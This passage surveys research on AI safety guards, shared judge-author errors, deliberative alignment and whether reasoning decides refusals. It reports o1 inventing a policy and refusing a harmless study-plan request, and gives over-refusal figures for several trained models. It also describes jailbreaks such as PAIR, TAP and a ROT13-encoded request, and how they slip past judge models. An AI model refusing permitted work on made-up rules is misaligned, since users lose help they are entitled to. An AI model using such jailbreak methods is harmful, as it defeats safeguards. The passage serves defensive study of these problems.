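*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can report on itself fairly well. It had a model deliberate and then commit to a decision label, and compared that label with outside judges' verdicts on the final reply. The label agreed with each judge about as well as the judges agreed with one another. That agreement was only moderate, which also casts doubt on any harmful compliance rate that relies on a single judge model.

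### Guard models that read a written policy

Many guard models sort text into categories fixed during training, which doesn't help a bank that has its own rules about investment advice. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a policy supplied by the deployer and write out their reasoning before giving a label. The bank can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for products used by teenagers.

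In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model judged texts under several policies at once and scored a point only if it was right about all of them. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and GPT-5 with thinking scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool from which OpenAI developed the safeguard models, scored 52.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If there were ten policies and errors on them were unrelated, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each.

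OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's written reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy. It also considers such reasoning too slow and expensive to use on all of a platform's content. Internally, it uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the check while the user is already reading. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

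In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy and speed of several guards on the same four processors. They also trained their own guard to reason only about the policies that are difficult for it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that break a rule and the share of rule-breaking texts that the guard flags. The table shows the average over six test sets.

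| Guard | F1 (%) | Seconds per check | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.7 | 1.4 | 21 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 83.3 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 83.9 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0 | 22.1 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
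| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 90.3 | 3.9 | 121 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 90.3 | 7.5 | 669 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 89.7 | 11.6 | 1,069 |

Written reasoning helped very little here. It added at most one point for DynaGuard and AdaGuard, and gpt-oss-safeguard was least accurate at its highest reasoning effort, where a check took over a minute. A general model not trained as a guard did as well as the best of these models in half the time.

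An F1 near 90% also would not hold in a deployment where harm is rare. The judge with 98% detection and 9% false alarms would have an F1 of about 95% on equal numbers of harmful and benign answers, but only about 2% on the bank's 100,000.

Reasoning helps more when the rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked which rules each conversation broke. At the first level, each rule applied independently. The second level added exceptions and conditions. For example, a bank's assistant might be barred from discussing another person's account unless that person has granted power of attorney. The third level restated everything in invented terms, so that models could not rely on what they had learned about safety in training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly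 the right set of rules.

| Model | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

On a looser score that allowed small mistakes, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference at the first level but added 5.5 points at the second and 14.5 at the third. A common mistake on separate rules was reacting to a keyword without checking who used it and how. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim it had only quoted or denied.

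gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on interacting rules rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. A bank could not get all of that gain just by splitting up its policy, because the researchers also supplied the relevant context for each rule. Making nearly thirty calls per conversation would also be expensive. The test is stricter than a bank needs, though, because the conversations broke five to seven rules on average, and a guard could list the wrong rules and still be right to block the answer.

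A guard can ignore the policy it reads. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and tested whether the guard now called the texts safe. Qwen3 4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with thinking. DynaGuard 8B, a guard trained for written policies, did so only 36% of the time. If the bank lifted a restriction, a guard like this would often keep enforcing it.

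Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, compared a policy in an agent's own prompt with a separate guard. The guard cut the success rate of attacks by a further 40% to 44% and rejected fewer benign actions. Shang and colleagues had trained the guard on examples from the same kinds of policy, so some of its advantage may come from that training rather than from being separate.

### When the judge and the author make the same mistake

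A harmful answer reaches the user only if the author writes it and the judge passes it. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the author answers, b the share that the judge misses, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. The share that gets past both is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If a and b are both 10% and the errors are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get through. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% get through.

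The results from *SelfDefend* let us estimate the overlap when one model does both jobs. The next table shows results for GPT-4 with the direct prompt. In PAIR and TAP, another model rewrites a request repeatedly until GPT-4 answers it. DrAttack splits the request into parts, Puzzler replaces it with clues, and the MultiJail requests used here are in Bengali. The last column is the product ab. All figures are percentages of requests.

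| Attack | Author answered | Judge missed | Got past both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33 | 11 | 10 | 3.6 |
| TAP | 31 | 10 | 8 | 3.1 |
| DrAttack | 74 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Puzzler | 90 | 27 | 26 | 24.3 |
| MultiJail | 7.6 | 14.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On PAIR, GPT-4 missed eleven harmful requests when it acted as the judge. When asked to respond to the requests directly, it answered ten of those eleven, although it answered only a third of the requests overall. The correlation between missing a request and answering it is about 0.43. On MultiJail, the judge missed more requests than the model answered, but combining the judge with the model's own refusals still worked almost as well as two unrelated checks would.

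PAIR and TAP had searched for wordings that worked on GPT-4, which may be why those wordings also worked on GPT-4 as judge. The scoring could also have contributed to the overlap in failures, because Wang, Wu and colleagues counted these two attacks as successful whenever the reply lacked a refusal phrase. If the rewriting had made a request harmless, the model would be right to answer it and the judge right to pass it, but both would be scored as failing. With only 100 requests per attack, a few such cases would account for much of the overlap.

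The tests described so far mostly suggest that a judge's quality matters more than whether it comes from a different family of models. Replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5 helped greatly, but GPT-3.5 was stronger as well as different. When Llama 2 judged GPT-3.5's answers instead of its own, its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 38%. The small judges in *SelfDefend* came from a different family than GPT-4 but learned from its verdicts, so they may have copied its blind spots.

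Research on shared errors outside jailbreaking suggests that using a judge from a different model family helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and found more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. A deployer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may therefore get fewer errors in total, but a larger fraction of them may be shared with the model that wrote the answer, if that model is also strong.

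*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but they still shared a blind spot. Reading the verdicts with probes instead of from the models' text cut the share of false claims that both models judged true from 13.3% to 9.1%. This drop came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text (0.28 against 0.25). The experiment did not test one model judging another's answers, where the correlation could be higher still.

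A different kind of judge may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and cheaper models built to return decisions applied written scoring guides. The two kinds made many of the same errors, and moving to each vendor's more expensive tier did not remove the overlap. One possible cause is that the guides left some conventions unstated, so every judge took the words too literally. If the bank's policy is vague about the difference between explaining an investment and recommending it, a second judge that reads the same policy may well make the same mistake as the first.

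## Can a model be made to reason over written rules before it answers?

A guard model that reads a policy applies it in a separate call. The model that answers the user can also apply a policy in its own chain of thought, if it has the rules available and tends to consult them. In 2024 OpenAI described how it had trained its reasoning models to consult such rules. Other researchers insert rules or short reminders during the model's reasoning, without changing its weights.

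### The case for reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why models with safety training still answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. They must respond at once, with no time to work through borderline cases, and they have never seen the rules. In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the boundary from large numbers of labelled examples. A model that knows the text of a rule and has time to apply it should be able to draw the boundary more accurately. In the terms used earlier, this should raise d′ rather than just make the model refuse more often.

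Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how fraudsters word messages asking for passcodes. The question resembles a request for a fraudulent message, so a model that reacts to the wording may refuse. A model that reasons can recall a rule against helping with fraud, note that the rule allows advice on avoiding fraud, and list warning signs without writing a usable message.

OpenAI's example is a request written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user asked how to take payments for a pornographic website that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request, identified the user's attempt to trick it, and recalled the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refused. A model that answered without this reasoning could easily have missed the harm, which is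 visible only in the decoded text.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI calls its method deliberative alignment. It starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.

The next step is to produce examples of good reasoning. For each conversation, software puts the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the system prompt. A model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that also has access to the policy scores these examples and filters out the poor ones.

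The software then deletes the policy from the system prompt, leaving a request, reasoning that cites the policy, and an answer. OpenAI fine-tunes the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone, so the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require people to write or label the answers. The model responds to more requests, the reward model scores the responses against the policy, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

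This training teaches the model, by changing its weights, to write down what it remembers of a rule and apply it to the request each time it answers. That written reasoning is the text-based check, not the training itself. In earlier methods, developers used written rules only to label the training examples, so the model had no text to recall.

If the policy is stored in the weights, the model doesn't have to read it with every request, but the policy is harder to change. The bank's own list of permitted topics would still have to go in the system prompt.

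### Results for o1

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers directly. The table gives percentages from five of the tests. The harmless text requests come from XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe output | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic conversations with real users: safe output | 94.5 | 98 |
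| Harmless requests that sound harmful: answered | 92.4 | 94 |
| Harmful requests with images: safe output | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48 | 96 |

If every safe output counts as a refusal, d′ rises from about 2.0 to 3.0 for the difficult harmful requests and XSTest combined, and from about 2.3 to 3.5 for the requests with images. GPT-4o refused more than half of the harmless requests with images, while o1 answered nearly all of them and produced unsafe output only slightly more often than GPT-4o.

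This pattern would be expected if OpenAI's argument is right, but the comparison cannot show that reasoning over the policy caused it. o1 was a stronger model than GPT-4o, much of its training was different, and the system card has no results for a version of o1 without deliberative alignment.

The same problem affects a test that is closer to the bank's situation. A system message told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away the solution, and a user tried to trick it into revealing the answer. GPT-4o kept to the rule 33% of the time and o1 did so 95% of the time. But OpenAI had also trained o1 on examples of conflicting messages to make it prioritize system messages over users' messages, and that may account for much of the gain.

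The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method works well for enforcing a content policy, but notes that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not reason this way. Attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. He also worries about the training loop, in which a model judges outputs against the rules without human feedback. If the rules or the model's initial judgment are wrong, training could entrench the mistake.

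A model that recalls rules from memory can also invent one. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for signs of deception in about 100,000 of the o1 series' responses to artificial ChatGPT requests. It flagged 0.17% of them. In about half of those, or 0.09% of the total, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. One user asked for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI, concluded "It's doping" and refused.

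At that rate, the bank's assistant would wrongly withhold information in about 90 of every 100,000 answers, nearly as many as the 100 harmful answers in the earlier example. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor checked for deception, not for refusals of harmless requests.

### Open versions of the method

OpenAI did not release its training data, so other researchers built their own. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, read each request with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, whether they used only relevant rules, and the quality of the reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those.

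Fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples had a large effect on five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The average share of safe responses to four sets of harmful requests rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest, with 32 billion. Scores in mathematics, coding and science fell by an average of about one point.

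To find out whether the written reasoning mattered, Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained models on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The smallest reasoning model then gave safe responses only 54.1% of the time. An 8B reasoning model reached 89.5%, compared with 94.6% after training on the full examples, so the difference was smaller for the larger model. Conventional models did better without the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses 97.7% of the time after training on the answers alone and 91.4% after training on the reasoning as well. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar style of the reasoning data disrupted what these models had already learned about safety.

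All 1,000 requests in STAR-1 are harmful, so a model could learn from them to refuse too readily. Two of the fine-tuned models answered an average of only 68.9% of the harmless XSTest questions. Also training on up to 915 similarly worded benign requests raised that to 78.1%, but the average share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. If safe responses are again counted as refusals, d′ was about 2.0 before and 2.1 after, so the benign examples made the models more willing to answer but hardly improved their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

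*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) describes a way to produce the training data without a reasoning model. The researchers used copies of Mixtral 8x22B, a conventional model. One copy listed the possible intentions behind a request, others took turns correcting and extending the reasoning over five written policies, and a last one removed repetition and steps that were deceptive or broke the policies. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7B models on 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones. For comparison, they trained the same models on the datasets' original answers, which contain no reasoning. The table gives percentages, except for d′, which is calculated from the two columns before it.

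| Model | Fine-tuning | Knowledge questions correct | Jailbreaks handled safely | XSTest questions answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 35.4 | 51.1 | 98.8 | 2.3 |
| | Original answers | 31.4 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 1.6 |
| | Reasoning and answers | 34.5 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 75.8 | 72.8 | 99.2 | 3.0 |
| | Original answers | 55.7 | 59.5 | 98.0 | 2.3 |
| | Reasoning and answers | 60.5 | 95.4 | 93.6 | 3.2 |

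Training on reasoning made Mistral 7B better at telling jailbreaks from harmless questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, which already had safety training, mostly became more likely to refuse, and it lost 15 points on knowledge questions. For both models, training on the reasoning data worked much better than training on the original answers. Some of that advantage may come from better answers, because the reasoning data also replaced the original answers with new ones.

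The quality of the reasoning seems to affect mainly false refusals. Models fine-tuned on reasoning written by a single copy of Mixtral, without the rounds of correction, were about as safe but refused clearly more of the harmless questions. Kumarage and colleagues think these models had learned a superficial version of the policies.

### Where the trained models still fail

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what is left of a model's old behaviour after this kind of training. They had seven reasoning models (the teachers) write reasoning for the 41,000 requests from which STAR-1 was selected. They then fine-tuned six conventional models (the students), with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the results.

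Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training requests, but their students were not always safer. Weak teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. The 14B student lost about half of its score on mathematics and knowledge questions after learning from a 1.5B teacher.

The students also gave inconsistent answers. The researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request and found that in many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Even the unsafe responses usually contained reasoning in the new style. A model can therefore deliberate before answering and still refuse a request on one attempt but comply on the next. For a bank, this means that a user who is refused may get an unsafe answer just by asking again.

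Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the students' unsafe responses to behaviour that remains from before fine-tuning. When a response was unsafe, the student's token probabilities and internal activations were closer to those of the original model. But fine-tuning taught the students to cite policies and refuse, so refusals would differ more from the original model's output even if the unsafe responses had some other cause.

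The researchers used the difference to choose among responses, generating eight and keeping the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, and by 22% to 48% when the students had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but their table shows average drops of 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. If the method simply favours refusals, it could also lead to more refusals of harmless requests.

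These results may not carry over to OpenAI's models. The student models were small and learned from another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's method starts with a model that can already reason.

### Adding the rules while the model reasons

A bank that cannot train a model can still give it written rules and control when it reads them. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, Align3. It divides the rules into behavioural rules, which describe a good answer, and safety rules, which set limits.

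Align3 first has the model reason about the behavioural rules so that it plans the most helpful answer it can. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software inserts the safety rules and has the model revise its reasoning. Just before answering, the model checks its plan against all the rules. For a question about investing, the bank's assistant might plan a clear explanation of two funds, remove a sentence that recommends one of them, and then check that the plan still includes the fees. This all happens in one response, but the deployer must be able to insert text into the chain of thought, which the makers of many closed models do not allow.

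To test the method, Zhang, Li and colleagues built SpecBench, which has 1,500 requests in five settings, including travel planning and stories for children. Each setting has about ten behavioural and ten safety rules. Two thirds of the requests try to make the model break a safety rule, often in disguise. Let V be 1 if a response breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and let B be the share of relevant behavioural rules that it satisfies. The score is

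s = (1 − V)(0.3 + 0.7B)

A safe response that satisfies seven of ten behavioural rules scores 0.79, but a response that breaks any safety rule scores 0, however helpful it is. Because a safe but useless response scores 0.3, a model that refused everything would score about 30%.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B. Every method included the full set of rules in the prompt. "Longer thinking" makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop, and "repeated revision" has it revise its answer 15 times. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

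| Method | Responses that broke no safety rule | Behavioural rules satisfied | Score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 64.3 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 946 |
| Thinking | 70.0 | 73.8 | 57.3 | 1,550 |
| Longer thinking | 70.1 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 62.9 | 1,832 |
| Repeated revision, no thinking | 67.2 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 37,626 |

Align3 raised the safety score by more than six points without lowering the behavioural score, which would have fallen if the model had started refusing harmless requests. Longer thinking used as many tokens but produced no gain, so Align3's improvement must come from the instructions in the inserted text. With Align3, almost one response in four still broke a safety rule.

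The paper's headline gain of 11.89 points is Align3's improvement over no thinking. Ordinary thinking accounts for 6.29 of those points and Align3 adds the other 5.6, though the paper's text mistakenly gives Align3's share as 6.29. On a weaker 8B reasoning model, Align3 raised the score from 35.0% to 42.8%.

Thinking raised the score of all six sizes of Qwen3 on SpecBench, but in *OffTopicEval* it lowered the score of every Qwen3 model that could switch thinking on or off. The position of the rules may explain part of the difference. SpecBench puts them in the same message as the request, while *OffTopicEval* puts them in a system prompt. The tasks also differ, since most rules in SpecBench concern how to answer a request, while *OffTopicEval* tests the decision whether to answer at all. Even in SpecBench, thinking lowered the safety scores of the two smallest models by about three points.

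GPT-5-chat, tested without a thinking mode, scored highest at 82.1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute much of this result to its training, which rewards helpfulness only when an answer is safe. Deliberating before answering can therefore make up for some weaknesses in training, but a better-trained model may not need it.

### Short reminders at the right moment

Other methods insert a short phrase instead of the rules, and differ mainly in when they insert it. SafePath opens the chain of thought with a safety phrase. Periodic self-reflection makes the model review its reasoning at intervals, and SafeRemind inserts a reminder where the model is uncertain. A phrase at the start is simple to add, but it is also added to harmless requests, such as a question about Saturday opening hours. Later reminders can be based on what the model has written, but they may come after it has already settled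 on a harmful plan.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, which uses a separate reward model to score each step of the reasoning for safety. SafeThink intervenes only when a step scores below a threshold. It then discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again.

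The researchers tested six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text, using four sets of jailbreaks. The results for R1-Onevision illustrate why they thought such a method was needed. On one set of jailbreaks, training in reasoning raised compliance from 19.1% in the base model to 69.1%, and SafeThink lowered it to 5.7%. On a different set, SafeThink lowered LlamaV-o1's compliance from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a test of mathematics with images was 65.2% without SafeThink and 65.0% with it. Like the language tasks used to test the self-reminder, this test provides little evidence about false refusals.

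Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model forms its plan early and then elaborates it, so an early correction changes the steps that follow.

The phrase was essential, because without it the software could sample up to 20 alternatives for an unsafe step and find none that passed the threshold, while two samples were enough when it was included. "Wait, think again" did not work, which agrees with the failure of longer thinking in SpecBench. A model under attack seems to need a pointer towards safety and to gain little from more time alone. However, the researchers chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four sets of jailbreaks on which they tested it, so it may work less well on new attacks.

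*SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also scores every step, using a list of sensitive words, a small language model and a check of how the step fits into the overall reasoning. It stops the response if a step is clearly unsafe. If the score is ambiguous, it paraphrases the step several times and rewrites the step if the paraphrases receive very different scores.

On 195 jailbreaks, this cut the harmful compliance rate of Qwen3 8B from 59.0% to 12.3%, whereas a filter on the finished answer cut it only to 45.1%. But accuracy also fell from 89.8% to 82.7% on school mathematics and from 69.8% to 63.3% on programming. Pan and colleagues suggest that some of the test questions contained safety risks, which seems unlikely for school mathematics. Interference with harmless reasoning seems a more likely cause. The losses also matter more than the paper's phrase "without a significant decline"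 suggests, because almost all of a bank's customers ask harmless questions.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the weaknesses of reasoning models. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests well with the chain of thought switched off but poorly with it on. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but reasoning interfered with their refusals. The researchers therefore trained them to decide whether to comply before reasoning.

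The PreSafe method starts by recording which requests a safe model refuses. This can be the model being trained, with its chain of thought switched off. A small classifier learns to predict these decisions. During fine-tuning, a temporary extra layer has to reproduce the classifier's predictions from the model's activations after the model has read the request but before it writes anything. A probe only reads such activations, whereas this training changes them so that they indicate more clearly whether to refuse. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about the rest. The researchers then remove the extra layer, so the finished model needs no additional software.

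They compared PreSafe with R2D, an earlier method that trains a model to consider safety while it reasons. The table shows refusal rates in percent for two of the six models, on 313 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Added training | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | None | 34.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| | R2D | 83.7 | 38.2 | 1.3 |
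| | PreSafe | 94.6 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 73.6 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| | R2D | 98.5 | 71.8 | 1.6 |
| | PreSafe | 95.5 | 10.8 | 2.9 |

R2D made these two models refuse more requests of every kind, while PreSafe made them much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. With PreSafe, all six models still refused 7% to 14% of ordinary instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A bank, for example, could hardly use an assistant that refused one ordinary request in ten.

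The early decision mattered most for disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests hidden in elaborate scenarios, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B complied 64.4% of the time before added training. Fine-tuning without the extra layer lowered the rate to 53.6%, and the full method lowered it to 18.8%.

These results do not refute the case for deliberative alignment. The models that Chen and colleagues started from had been trained to reason about mathematics and code, with little attention to safety, so they had no policy to apply in their chains of thought. When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained the same 7B model to reason over written policies, it complied with 12.4% of the WildJailbreak requests. The two studies used different judge models, so this does not show that STAR-1 is the better method. It shows that reasoning need not weaken refusals if the training covers safety.

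A model that decides early also cannot use anything its reasoning would have uncovered. To refuse the ROT13 request before writing a word, it would have to recognise what the user is asking for while the text is still encoded.

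## Does the written reasoning decide whether the model refuses?

Reasoning over rules can only help if the outcome is still undecided when the model starts to write. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in four open reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Phi-4 Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 20B. They conclude that whether these models refuse or comply is mostly determined before they write a word, and that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

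They chose requests on which the models make many mistakes. Of the 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 are jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 are expert-written requests about weapons, terrorism and crime. Another 2,885 requests are benign but look harmful. Qwen3 8B complied with 86.9% of these harmful requests but only 11.9% of those in AdvBench, a standard set on which most of the models did well. Four guard models labelled the final answers.

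### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the eventual answer would be a refusal, using the activations in each model's last layer at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe ranked the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. A similar classifier given only the first written word did little better than chance.

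The researchers also trained probes at 20 points in the input. The probes predicted poorly over most of the request and improved sharply near the end, so the signal appears at about the time the model finishes reading the request.

Another measure tracks the signal through the reasoning. Let μR be the average activations for requests that end in refusal, μC the average for those that end in compliance, and V the total variance within the two groups. Then

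J = ‖μR − μC‖² / V

is large when the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. J was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. The drop does not have to mean that the decision reopens, because activations in the middle also represent whatever the model is writing about at that point. Five more models had the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3 32B.

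The probe may be detecting how harmful a request looks rather than the model's decision about whether to refuse. Models refuse openly harmful requests more often than well-disguised ones, so a classifier given only the requests might also predict many refusals. The control with the first written word doesn't rule this out. Reporting results separately for harmful and benign requests removes the biggest difference between requests, but some jailbreaks still hide their purpose better than others.

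### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight chains of thought per request. They cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and generated eight final answers from every cut. Let q be the share of the eight answers that are refusals. The variance at that cut is

4q(1 − q)

The variance is 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the eight answers that refuse. It is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if four refuse and four comply. If only one refuses, the variance is 4 × 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.44. If a coin toss decided every answer, the average variance would be 0.875.

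The average variance was below 0.2 for all four models at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts. If even one of the eight answers differs, the variance is at least 0.44, so more than half of the cuts must have produced eight matching answers. Some cuts may still have left the outcome open, because the average would also be just under 0.2 if 22% of them left refusal and compliance equally likely and the rest settled the outcome completely.

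All eight answers start from the same cut, so low variance means only that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there. The outcome could still change from one cut to the next. A model could refuse all eight times after 20% of its reasoning and comply all eight times after finishing it, and the variance would be zero at both points. The error rates at different lengths suggest that some outcomes did change. In every model except GPT-OSS, more reasoning tended to raise compliance with both harmful and benign requests. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point had little further effect.

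The first 20% is also part of the reasoning. If a model works out in its opening sentences that a request is a disguised attempt at fraud, and the rest confirms this, the variance at the first cut will be low even though the reasoning decided the outcome.

### Turning thinking off

The researchers also compared full reasoning with none. They generated 32 answers to each request in both conditions and labelled the request by what most answers did. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 70% to 97% of requests had the same label with and without reasoning.

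None of the models improved on both kinds of error. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more, so they gave fewer false refusals but more harmful answers. GPT-OSS did the opposite. The results were similar when the researchers counted any movement in the right direction, even if the majority stayed the same, though Phi-4 was a mild exception.

These results are stronger evidence that thinking fails to improve decisions than that it has no influence on them. If it had no influence, labels would change only by chance, mainly on requests where the 32 answers were almost evenly split. Chance seems unlikely to explain all of the changes, since they affect up to 30% of requests and mostly go in one direction. The comparison is also somewhat artificial for models like Olmo 3 7B Think, which always reason before answering, because their training did not prepare them to answer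 without reasoning.

*UtilityBench* (2026) tested models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline for reasons other than harm. It found that thinking made four models more accurate on the questions they should answer, but they also answered more of those they should have declined. This resembles what happened to Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4, and it fits the drop in out-of-scope refusals when Qwen-3 models had thinking switched on.

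### Sentences that change direction

A chain of thought can look like deliberation. When a customer asks how fraudsters word their messages, the bank's assistant might write, "This could help a scammer, so I should decline," and then, "But the customer may want to recognise these messages, so I can help." Ri and colleagues tested whether reversals like this affect the answer.

The researchers used 500 requests, half harmful and half benign, with four chains of thought for each. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever the stance reversed, the researchers cut the chain before and after the reversal and generated 100 final answers from each cut. A drop from 96 refusals to 95 would mean the reversal made no difference, while a drop from 90 to 20 would mean it did.

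Only 15% to 34% of the chains contained a reversal, and 71% to 92% of the reversals had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers were already the same. When a reversal had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time.

Some reversals therefore changed the outcome. Olmo averaged 1.43 reversals per chain, of which 0.19 were significant, or about one for every five chains. GPT-OSS reversed less often, 0.32 times per chain, but more than a quarter of its reversals were significant.

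The test could also have missed some real effects. With 100 answers on each side of a reversal, and refusals making up half of those before it, that share would have to change by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Labelling errors could also have added false reversals, since all three models agreed on only 64.4% of sentences. Most importantly, the test does not cover the majority of chains, which never change direction. If the reasoning in a chain supports refusal from beginning to end, it may still cause the refusal.

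### Retesting added safety text and safety training

If models mostly continue in the direction they start in, a safety phrase at the beginning should simply make them refuse more. Ri and colleagues tested this with SafePath, periodic self-reflection and SafeRemind, along with six training methods. These included STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of reasoning over written policies, and RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. The table shows some of the results. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and d′ is calculated from them.

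| Model | Added method | Harmful compliance | False refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 86.9 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| | SafePath | 68.2 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| | STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 0.3 |
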